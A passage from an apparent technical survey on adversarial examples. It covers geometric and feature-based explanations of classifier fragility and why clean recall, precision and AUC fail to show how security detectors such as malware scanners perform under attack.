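Unlike the sphere data, real data do not vary equally in every direction. Gilmer and colleagues examined the effect of this difference on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, in which about 100 directions account for most of the variation. They constructed an error set that cuts off 1% of the images along the direction of greatest variation. The average distance from an image to that set was 6.59. An ordinary network they trained had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance from an image to its errors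 was only 1.3. The network's errors were therefore much closer than the geometry of the data requires.

Training can use some of that room to move errors farther from the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network with an error rate of 1.4% and an estimated distance of 5.0 to the nearest error. It made twice as many errors as their own network, but its errors were almost four times as far away. The true distance is probably somewhat smaller, since an attack does not always find the nearest error.

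Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, studied CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They looked for a region that holds about 5% of the images, roughly the error rate of good classifiers at the time, and chose it so that small changes could move as few other images as possible into it. An attacker who could change each pixel value by up to 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, could bring only 6.3% of test images into the region they found, including those already in it. A classifier that made all its errors there would be right on 93.7% of test images under any such attack. Earlier work by Mahloujifar and colleagues had put this figure at about 82%.

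Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not an important cause of existing classifiers' weakness on these image sets. That seems right, since ordinary networks classify almost nothing correctly under such attacks. But Prescott and colleagues do not show that anyone could train a classifier whose errors lie in that region. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that labels are essential for working out the limit, and the 93.7% comes from a calculation that ignores them. The achievable figure may be lower. Still, something besides the shape of the data must explain most of the gap. One possibility is that classifiers rely on cues an attacker can change.

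### Class regions that nearly fill the input space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the explanation in the classifier. They studied a network that classifies 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0% under attack, again with changes of up to 8 per pixel value. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers. For each class, they estimated how many dimensions there are in the region of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence.

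To sample a region, the researchers started with images of random noise and adjusted each one until the network was confident enough. They then computed the variance λ of the samples along each principal direction and used the variances to calculate the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ². This ratio is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction and 3,072 if they vary equally in all directions. It was about 3,060 for the network's regions and about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the regions and about 20 for the photographs. The network is confident that a vast number of images show, for example, a cat, but nearly all of them look like noise to a person.

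A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every point. In a simplified model where the regions are ellipsoids, the expected squared distance from a random image to a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises to 3,072. The model shows the direction of the effect but not its size, because an attack that changes every value by 8/255 moves an image a squared distance of only about 3.

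Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 networks of varying robustness. Networks with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional regions, which were farther from random images. Even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions by the participation ratio. In a few classes with the lowest dimension, the samples began to look recognisably like a horse, dog or deer. The pattern also held for the larger images in ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, where an ordinary network had class regions of over 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528.

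The comparison across networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sampling starts from noise, which already varies in every direction. If a network needs only a slight adjustment to become confident, the samples will stay spread out almost like the original noise, and the estimated dimension will be high. A fragile network might therefore have a high estimate partly because it is fragile. Also, no one reduced the dimension directly to see whether robustness followed. The account does offer a quantity that training can change. Salvatore and colleagues contrast it with the dimension of the input space, which is fixed, and that of the data, which is low to begin with.

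### Larger inputs

If high dimension makes errors closer, the same picture should be easier to attack at a higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this with 192 networks in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They used photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated images, and shrank each picture to four sizes between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. For each network, they measured the smallest mean squared change per pixel value that let an attack succeed on 90% of the images.

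For the most robust network at each size, the change an attacker needs, averaged over the pixels, fell by a factor of about 6 for food images and over 20 for AI-generated images as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. The networks for larger images were typically more accurate on clean images, even though they were less robust. At a fixed error rate, the sphere formula predicts a 39-fold fall, matching the increase in the number of pixels, so the effect in these tests has the predicted direction but is smaller. The total change needed over the whole image grew by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.7, but it became less noticeable because it was spread over many more pixels.

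The same study casts doubt on the usual theoretical explanation. In a 2019 paper, Shafahi and colleagues proved that adversarial samples are almost inevitable in high dimensions, even for a perfect classifier, provided that no class is packed too densely into a small part of the input space. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves a kind of converse, that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a very small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volumes of their image classes and found that they shrink at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. With volumes this small, the minimum probability in Shafahi and colleagues' formula falls below zero, so the formula sets no real lower limit. It therefore doesn't rule out robust classifiers for such images, but small volumes alone don't guarantee them, because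 the classes also have to be far enough apart.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of resolution comes from the interplay of geometry and data or from the design of neural networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gives some theoretical support for the second possibility. It proves that a small change to an input can reverse the output of a convolutional network with random weights, before any training. The size of the change relative to the input is on the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of values at each position. An ordinary colour image has only three values per pixel, too few for the bound to be informative, so the proof does not settle the question for photographs.

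## Which learned cues let an attacker change the verdict?

Training gives weight to any cue that helps predict the label, including cues that an attacker can easily change. A malware scanner might learn, for example, that malicious files often lack a publisher's name. That cue would raise recall on an ordinary test set, but anyone can fill in a name. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that a tail or ears are no more natural to an image classifier than any other equally predictive feature. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which depends on how well a feature predicts the label, not on how easily someone could alter it.

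### A detector that adds up weak cues

Suppose a detector computes 10,000 independent features of each file. Every feature has a mean of 0.05 on malicious files and −0.05 on harmless files, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The sign of a single feature gives the right class only 52% of the time. The detector adds up all 10,000 features with equal weight and flags the file if the total is above zero.

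For a malicious file, the total has a mean of 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 and a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, so the threshold is five standard deviations below the mean. Recall is Φ(5), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 5, which is about 0.9999997. The detector misses about one malicious file in 3.5 million and wrongly flags harmless files at the same rate.

An attacker lowers every feature of a malicious file by 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation. The total falls by 1,000, which moves its mean to −500 and reduces recall to Φ(−5), or about 0.0000003. Raising or lowering each feature by 0.1 at random would typically move the total by only 10.

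After the attack, each feature of a malicious file has a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 1, exactly as in harmless files. No classifier that uses only these features can tell the two apart, whatever its threshold, so its recall on the altered files equals its false positive rate.

Adding more weak cues raises recall on clean data but lowers it under attack. With 100 weak cues, recall is 69% before the attack and 31% after it. With 1,000, it is 94% before and 6% after.

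### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that this arithmetic is the main reason neural networks are vulnerable, rather than the extreme non-linearity blamed in earlier speculation. Their argument starts with a linear score, w·x, where w holds the weights and x the features. If an attacker can change each feature by at most ε, they lower the score most by moving every feature by ε against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of features. For a fixed ε, this drop grows in proportion to n. In the worked example, it is 0.1 × 1 × 10,000 = 1,000.

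A logistic regression model, which is linear, had an error rate of 1.6% when telling ordinary handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing every pixel's brightness by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the most damaging direction raised the error rate to 99%. People can still read the altered digits easily.

Although deep networks are not linear, many of their components are nearly linear because that makes the networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected that one step, computed as if the network were linear, would be enough to fool it. With the same limit of 0.25 per pixel, a single step raised a deep network's error rate on digits to 89.4%. The explanation also accounts for attacks that carry over from one model to another, because models trained on the same task learn similar weights. When the deep network and a linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the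 same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

Later evidence counts against the strict version of the explanation, in which a network behaves linearly all the way from an image to its altered copy. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided the path between the two into stretches on which the network is exactly linear, and found many of them, significantly more than on a path in a random direction. A score can still fall fairly steadily across many linear stretches, so small changes may add up even in a network that is not linear overall. A model also doesn't have to be linear to be vulnerable. The decision tree in the vehicle study changes its verdict in jumps, and its recall still fell to 5%.

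### When accuracy and robustness conflict

In the worked example, every feature is weak and the attacker can reverse them all. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a classifier that also has one strong feature, which the attacker cannot reverse. In the paper's model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.05, these are the weak features of the worked example.

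The attacker may change each feature by up to ε, which is at least 2η, or 0.1 in this case. That is enough to reverse every weak feature, but reversing the sign of x₁ would take a change of more than 1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

δ × p/(1 − p).

If p is 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data can then get at most 19% right under attack, and one with 96% accuracy can get at most 76%. A classifier that uses only x₁ scores 95% with or without an attack, the maximum the theorem allows at that clean accuracy.

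The same reasoning limits a detector's adversarial recall, whatever its clean recall. After the attack, the weak features of a malicious file look like those of a harmless one, and only x₁ still helps tell them apart. However, 5% of harmless files also have x₁ = +1. If the detector's false positive rate is 1%, it can flag at most a fifth of these harmless files. It cannot distinguish them from altered malicious files with x₁ = +1, so it flags at most a fifth of those too. Since 95% of malicious files have x₁ = +1, adversarial recall is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is 1.9%.

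The conflict depends on assuming that p is below 1 and that the attacker can reverse everything else. If x₁ were always right, a classifier could use it alone and be perfectly accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they have in effect assumed that no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on this task. More training data would not remove the conflict, because the theorem covers every possible classifier.

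A classifier can also fail under attack when accuracy and robustness don't conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier is possible, but ordinary training finds an accurate one that isn't robust. So a large fall in recall doesn't prove that the defender had to choose between accuracy and robustness.

The training objective determines which cues a classifier uses. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in their model, a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way relies mainly on the weak features, and its accuracy is above 99% on clean data and below 1% under attack. If training instead minimises the loss under the worst permitted change, the classifier gives the weak features no weight and has accuracy p in both cases. They saw a similar pattern on real digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated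 with the label, while an adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only a few strongly correlated pixels was even more robust than the adversarially trained one.

### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues investigated whether image classifiers depend on such cues. They call a feature f useful if its average agreement with the label, E[y·f(x)], is positive, and robust if that average stays positive after the attacker makes the worst permitted change. A useful feature that fails this test is a "non-robust feature", or brittle cue. In the model with ε = 0.1, the attack lowers the average for a weak feature from 0.05 to −0.05 and the average for x₁ from 0.90 to 0.80, so only x₁ is robust.

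The researchers trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a target class, altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on only the altered images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

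Ilyas and colleagues built two versions of this training set. In one, they picked the target class at random, so what a person sees in an image did not predict its label. In the other, the target depended on the true class, so all dogs, for example, got the same wrong label. A network that learned what dogs look like from this second version would misclassify every dog in the test. They repeated the experiment on a simplified form of ImageNet with a few broad classes such as dogs and birds.

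| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on ordinary simplified ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target fixed by true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the alterations must have contained cues that also predict the class of unaltered photographs. The first network had learned these cues because they work on ordinary data, and the attack succeeded by changing them. This may also explain why adversarial samples made for one network often fool others, since separately trained networks tend to learn the same cues. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a relabelled set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial samples.

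### Replies to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published that August, showed that the random-label result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small alteration can also slightly strengthen a robust cue. A linear classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-label set, but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the other set. The 43.7% in the table is therefore better evidence for brittle cues than the 63.3%.

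Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a comparable result without altering any images. Wallace trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace concluded that the labels pass on information about the first network, a process called distillation. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that such distillation can work only if the first network used cues that hold for new images, as they had claimed networks do.

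*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raised the most important objection by describing adversarial samples that do not use shared cues. Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still answered correctly. These changes fooled their target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these samples, the new network scored 2.5% on ordinary images, compared with 23.7% when standard adversarial samples were used.

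Nakkiran also constructed a task with no brittle cues. The images are all black or all white apart from slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. But when a deep network was trained until it fitted even the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel flipped its predictions on almost every test image. When Nakkiran stopped training early, the network was robust. Fitting mislabelled data too closely can therefore make a model vulnerable even without brittle cues.

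Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never claimed that all adversarial samples come from useful features. They had argued that fixing bugs in a model will not be enough as long as the model also relies on brittle cues, and Nakkiran's experiments do not refute this.

### Later findings

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether brittle cues are generally useful. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) summarises this line of work as finding that brittle cues help in ordinary supervised learning but do poorly when a model learns without labels or moves to a new task. That weakness matters little for a detector, which has a single labelled task and gains recall from any cue that works on it.

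Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often attacks use shared cues. They repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0% with random labels, close to the original result, and 33.4% with fixed labels, about ten points below the original. For each successful attack on a network, they then measured how much the alteration changed the average output of four other networks of the same design. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the difference between two ordinary images of the two classes.

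When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 3, on a scale of 0 to 255, about 40% of the successful samples scored below 0.1, which means they exploited quirks of the one network. At a limit of 8, only 0.2% scored that low. An attacker limited to very small changes often relies on such quirks, while one allowed larger changes mostly alters cues that other networks share. As a defence, random cropping, rotation and colour changes restored the right answer for 86% of samples built to exploit quirks, but 95% of standard adversarial samples kept their false class.

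Removing brittle cues from the training data is hard. Ilyas and colleagues also built a set of images meant to contain only the cues that an adversarially trained network uses, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. Crawford and colleagues found that a network trained this way classified 42.2% of images correctly under attack at a limit of 3, but only 2.0% at a limit of 8, where the adversarially trained network classified 61.6% correctly. Most successful attacks on the new network again used shared cues, so it had apparently learned brittle cues from the cleaned images.

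Medical images also contain brittle cues. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the relabelling experiment on five kinds of medical image. On tissue slides, the new network reached 59.24% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. They used only random target labels, so robust cues may account for part of this, as Goh found for CIFAR-10. An ordinary network's accuracy on the slides fell from 88.55% to 24.89% under blur, noise and similar distortions that no attacker had chosen. An adversarially trained network scored 45.78% on the distorted slides, which suggests that reliance on brittle cues caused part of the fall.

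Such cues may cause some errors on clean data too. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was wrong on 2,140 of them (4.3%), and the adversarially trained network alone was wrong on 5,002. Filtering out fine detail corrected 31.8% of the ordinary network's 2,140 errors. That figure may overstate the role of brittle cues, because the ordinary network had misclassified all 2,140 images, so any change could only improve its score.

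Researchers still disagree about how much of the problem brittle cues explain. Salvatore and colleagues trace it to the geometry of the regions a network assigns to each class, while *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes it to superposition. These explanations may be compatible, and a defender can act on the evidence about cues before the disagreement is resolved.

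### Changeable cues in security detectors

The relabelling experiments all used images. For other detectors, the evidence comes mainly from attacks that change particular cues and from what is known about those cues. The table gives common examples.

| Cue | Why it can predict the class | What limits an attacker who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Words in a message | Spam and legitimate mail differ in vocabulary | The message still has to sell the product |
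| Text strings in a program | Malware often contains typical addresses, commands or names | The program still needs some of this text when it runs |
| Padding and file size | Files made with the same tools have similar layouts | Very little, since unused bytes do not affect what a program does |
| Imports, the outside functions a program declares that it uses | Some functions are more common in malware | Adding functions is easier than hiding ones the program needs |
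| Writing style | Language models tend to choose predictable words | The text has to keep its meaning and remain readable |

Attackers who target these detectors face different limits from those in the worked example. They don't have to keep the change to each feature small, because nobody compares a malicious file with its original. Changing 100 features by 10 each lowers the total as much as changing all 10,000 by 0.1 each.

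But attackers can't change every cue. If the attacker in the worked example could move only 30% of the features, again by 0.1 each, recall would be 97.7%, whereas at 70% it would be 2.3%. How far recall falls depends on how much of the detector's evidence the attacker controls. Even an attacker who can only add material may control enough of it, as the simulated spammer did by adding words.

Feature attribution estimates how much each feature contributed to a verdict, so it can help find cues that an attacker could exploit. Wheeler and colleagues used it to choose which function names to replace. Their attack usually succeeded, so the detector had evidently learned to rely on names, which programmers can often choose freely. Binoculars similarly relies on how predictable a text's words are, which an attacker can change by substituting synonyms.

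An attribution score does not measure how easily an attacker could change a feature, so a defender has to assess that separately. Explanations that look sensible to people can also mislead. Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods that force explanations to make sense to people hide brittle cues the model uses.

The safest cues are those an attacker cannot change without giving up the attack. Ransomware, for example, has to encrypt its victim's files. But backup and disk-encryption programs also encrypt files, so this cue resembles x₁ with p below 1. A detector that relied on it alone would flag some of those harmless programs, and the attacker may be able to change the cues added to prevent this.

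A classifier can also look for traces of the alteration itself. Montaruli and colleagues counted signs of obfuscation in Python packages. Their new features, which included these counts, raised recall mainly on altered packages, so a test on clean data alone would have shown little benefit.

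## Why do recall and the other standard metrics miss the weakness?

A clean test barely registered the benefit of those obfuscation counts because clean recall depends only on a detector's verdicts on unaltered items. Let X be a random malicious item from the same source as the test set, and let f(x) be 1 if the detector flags item x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

clean recall = Pr[f(X) = 1],

where Pr stands for probability. Altered versions of X do not appear in the formula, so the detector's verdicts on them cannot affect the result.

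For worst-case recall, let S(x) be the set of all versions of x that the threat model allows. It includes x itself, since an attacker can always leave a file alone. Then

worst-case recall = Pr[f(x′) = 1 for every x′ in S(X)].

Worst-case recall counts an item as missed if even one allowed version evades the detector, however many others it flags. An actual attack A picks one allowed version, A(x), and adversarial recall is Pr[f(A(X)) = 1]. If the detector flags every allowed version of an item, it also flags the original and the version the attack picks, so worst-case recall can't exceed clean recall or adversarial recall. Like any recall figure, worst-case recall means little without a false positive rate.

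### Clean misses and evadable catches

An item counts as a worst-case miss in two situations. Either the detector misses the original, or it catches the original but misses some allowed version. No item can be in both situations, so the shares add up:

1 − worst-case recall = Pr[f(X) = 0] + Pr[f(X) = 1 and f(x′) = 0 for some x′ in S(X)].

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives this split for two-class classifiers in general, counting errors on both classes. It calls the first term the natural error, the second the boundary error and the sum the robust error. A correctly classified input adds to the boundary error only if the attacker can push it across the decision boundary, where the classifier's verdict changes.

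The hypothetical detector missed 10 of the 1,000 malicious files before the attack, and the attack got another 750 past it. If no permitted alteration could get any of the remaining 240 past it, the worst-case miss rate is 1% + 75% = 76%. If a stronger permitted attack could, the rate is higher. A test on unaltered files accurately measures the 1% but leaves out the misses caused by the attack.

Clean recall only sets a ceiling on worst-case recall. With a clean recall of 99%, worst-case recall can be anything from 0% to 99%. Zhang and colleagues constructed an extreme example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in short stretches, each as long as the largest change the attacker can make. A classifier that has learned every stretch makes no errors on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can push any input into a neighbouring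 stretch, so its error rate under attack is 100%. A classifier that labels everything positive is wrong on half of ordinary inputs, but its error rate under attack is also only 50%.

In the example, a moved input keeps its original label for scoring, even though the correct label at its new position is different. This makes sense for malware that looks harmless to the detector but still does damage, and less sense for a picture that has changed into a picture of something else.

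Zhang and colleagues also used the split to design TRADES, a training method that penalises the two kinds of error separately. Developers can choose how much weight to give the boundary error, which ordinary training does not penalise.

### Two detectors with one confusion matrix

Suppose a second detector produces the same results as the first on the original test set but keeps more of its recall under the same kind of attack.

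| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malicious files flagged | 990 of 1,000 | 990 of 1,000 |
| Harmless files flagged | 100 of 10,000 | 100 of 10,000 |
| Altered malicious files flagged | 240 of 1,000 | 870 of 1,000 |

The first two rows determine the confusion matrix for clean data. Any metric calculated from its four counts has the same value for both detectors. This includes recall, precision, accuracy, the false positive rate and the F1 score, which is 0.947.

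The area under the ROC curve (AUC) can also miss the weakness, even though it depends on the scores and not just on the verdicts at one threshold. Two detectors with the same confusion matrix can therefore have different AUCs. But suppose the only difference between them is that one has a cleaning step that removes a kind of padding found in none of the test files. The step leaves every test file unchanged, so both detectors give each file the same score. Their ROC curves and AUCs are identical, as is anything else computed from those scores. The cleaning step for look-alike letters that Shill and Nandi tested works much like this, since it leaves text in ordinary letters unchanged.

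A wide gap between the scores of malicious and harmless files does not guarantee robustness to attack either. The detector with 10,000 weak cues in the earlier example has an AUC of almost exactly 1 before the attack and 0.5 after it.

*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares three random forests trained to recognise a malware family called Mokes. The first was trained only on ordinary files. The second had one round of adversarial training, and the third had several, with a new attack on each retrained version. All three had an accuracy, precision and recall of 1.00 on the clean test set. When the researchers ran an automated attack against each forest, 46 of the 48 malicious files (95.83%) evaded the first, 3 (6.25%) evaded the second and none evaded the third. The test was small, but the difference between 46 and 0 is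 too large to be due to chance.

Models with equal scores on clean data often differ in other ways. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows that one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use. The paper gives examples from image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and genomics.

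A developer who chooses between models by clean accuracy can even pick the one that is weaker under attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) presents an image classifier built from units that behave like coupled oscillators. With two-dimensional oscillators, it classified 76.63% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. Switching to four dimensions improved its clean accuracy but sharply reduced its accuracy under attack.

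*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves an extreme version of the argument. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications, then checks it on held-out applications. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest company could plant a weakness that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly. Without the company's secret key, no feasible test would find even one application on which the tampered classifier and an honest one disagree, even if the honest one is perfectly robust.

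The theorem proves that two classifiers can agree on every input a tester could feasibly try and still differ completely in robustness. It applies to weaknesses planted on purpose, which only the holder of the key can exploit. Anyone may be able to exploit a natural weakness, and a directed attack can often find it, so the theorem doesn't rule out finding such weaknesses by testing.

### More clean test data

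A larger clean test set makes the estimate of clean recall more precise, but no closer to worst-case recall. With 100,000 malicious files instead of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval around a recall of 99% would narrow from 98.2–99.5% to about 98.9–99.1%, but the detector would still catch only 24% of the altered files.

The same is true of a perfect result. If a detector misses none of n random malicious files, its true miss rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, by a rule of thumb called the rule of three. Zero misses in 10,000 files put the upper limit on the miss rate at 0.03%. Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a trial detected no adverse events, and advises researchers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm.

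The 0.03% limit applies only when each kind of file is as common as it was in the source of the test set. Suppose the detector misses every file with a certain kind of padding, and one malicious file in 100,000 has such padding by chance. A random sample of 10,000 malicious files has a 90% chance of containing none of them. If the detector catches everything else, its true miss rate is 0.001%, well within the limit. But if an attacker adds the padding on purpose, the detector misses every file they send.

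Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million such trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker can search for it deliberately instead of relying on random trials.

Random sampling also can't establish the worst case for a single file. Suppose an attacker can choose any combination of 30 edits that don't affect what a program does, which gives 2³⁰, or about a billion, versions. If a tester tries 1,000 random versions and the detector flags them all, the rule of three puts the share that evade detection below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That still allows up to about three million evading versions, and the attacker needs only one. Carlini and colleagues see this as the main difficulty, because a few hundred or thousand samples are often enough to estimate an average but not a worst case. Uesato, O'Donoghue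 and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, add that a model with a low average loss can still do arbitrarily badly on any particular input.

### Averages that hide a collapse

Even when the test set includes attacked files, the collapse can be hard to see, depending on which metrics the tester reports. The table shows the invented detector's results on three test sets. All three contain the same 10,000 harmless files, and the last contains both the original and the altered malicious files.

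| Metric | Original malicious files | Altered malicious files | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.990 | 0.240 | 0.615 |
| Precision | 0.908 | 0.706 | 0.925 |
| F1 score | 0.947 | 0.358 | 0.739 |
| Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.922 | 0.928 |

Accuracy stays at 92.2% under attack because most of the files are harmless and nobody altered those. Accuracy barely changes when malware is rarer, falling from 99.0% to 98.9% on a million files of which 1,000 are malicious. Precision is higher on the combined set than on the clean one, but only because the combined set has twice as many malicious files.

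On a test set with equal numbers of original and altered malicious files, recall cannot fall below half of clean recall, even if every altered file evades. When Jurečková and colleagues tested their ordinary Mokes detector on a combined set, its recall fell from 1.00 to 0.51 and its precision stayed at 1.00, although 95.83% of the altered files evaded it. They describe the set as the clean test set plus altered counterparts of its malicious files, but their published figures for all three malware families fit a set to which they added only the altered files that evaded. For Mokes, such a set would contain 48 originals, all caught, and 46 altered copies, all missed, which gives a recall of 48/94, or 0.51. Recall on the 48 altered files alone would be 2/48, or about 4%.

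AUC averages recall over every false positive rate, including rates far too high for practical use. Suppose every altered file scores higher than 95% of the harmless files and lower than the other 5%. The AUC under attack is then 0.95, which looks good, but recall at a 1% false positive rate is zero.

Results for separate attacks can be similarly misleading. Suppose one attack gets 400 of the 990 detected files past the detector, and a second does the same for a different 350. Recall is 0.59 under the first attack and 0.64 under the second. An attacker who has both can use whichever works on a given file, which reduces recall to 0.24. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each item and then averaging, instead of averaging for each attack and then taking the worst average.

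Worst-case recall is itself an average over malicious items. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a figure such as 90% accuracy under attack gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, objects that the usual metric is calculated as if the attacker's starting point were random, when a real attacker may be able to choose it. If an attacker can send any malicious file, the worst case covers the choice of file as well as the alteration, so a detector that misses even one usable file scores zero.

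### The share of altered items

In the combined test set, the tester decided that half of the malicious files would be altered ones. Once the detector is in use, attackers decide. If they alter a share a of the malicious files, recall is

(1 − a) × 0.99 + a × 0.24 = 0.99 − 0.75a.

Recall is about 95% if attackers alter 5% of the files, 80% if they alter a quarter, and 24% if they alter all of them. Using recall on clean data as a forecast assumes that attackers will alter none.

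A developer can use the same formula to choose between detectors. If an alternative has a clean recall of 97% and an adversarial recall of 87%, its overall recall is 0.97 − 0.10a, which is higher than the first detector's once a exceeds 0.02/0.65, or about 3%. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a similar comparison for image classifiers, in which a particular defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and used the attack in the test. Goodfellow, a coauthor, argues in the paper that it is usually too optimistic to assume attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume they always are.

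These break-even points treat a as fixed, but attackers who learn that altered files get through more often have a reason to alter more of them. Overall recall can then fall from 99% towards 24% without any change in the detector.

Defenders may also underestimate the share of malicious files that attackers alter if they rely on their own records, because those mainly contain files the detector caught. Suppose attackers alter half of 1,000 malicious files. If the detector catches 495 of the 500 unaltered files and 120 of the 500 altered ones, altered files make up only about 20% of what it catches.

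### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also get through without altering any files. If a detector catches 99% of unaltered malicious files, the chance that it catches 100 independent ones in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Recall measures detection per file, but an attacker may need only one success in a whole campaign. With altered files and a recall of 24%, two attempts give the attacker a 94% chance.

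This calculation fits 100 unrelated files better than 100 variants of the same file, which a detector is likely to catch or miss together.

An attacker who finds one miss can also send the same item repeatedly, which researchers call a test set attack. Goodfellow considers an image classifier with a 2% error rate and an attacker who may submit 10,000 images. The attacker needs 50 tries on average to find the first mistake and repeats it for the remaining submissions, which raises the total error rate to 99.51%. To keep the total at 5%, the classifier would need an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 on ordinary data. Adversarial training does not help against this attack because it generally doesn't reduce errors on ordinary data and often increases them.

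The danger depends on what an attacker risks by failing. Goodfellow gives the example of someone trying to fool a face recognition system at a guarded entrance, who risks arrest each time. Someone who uploads fake images from anonymous accounts risks almost nothing and can see which ones a detector flags. They may have many images that would serve their purpose and need only one to pass. A detector with 99% accuracy on test images could therefore do poorly in practice, and passing the detector might even make the successful fake more believable.

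### Is only the test set wrong?

As far as the formula goes, recall is a sound metric that developers have measured on the wrong files. Adversarial recall is the same formula applied to altered items. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing defences, likewise defines accuracy once and applies it to clean, attacked and poisoned data.

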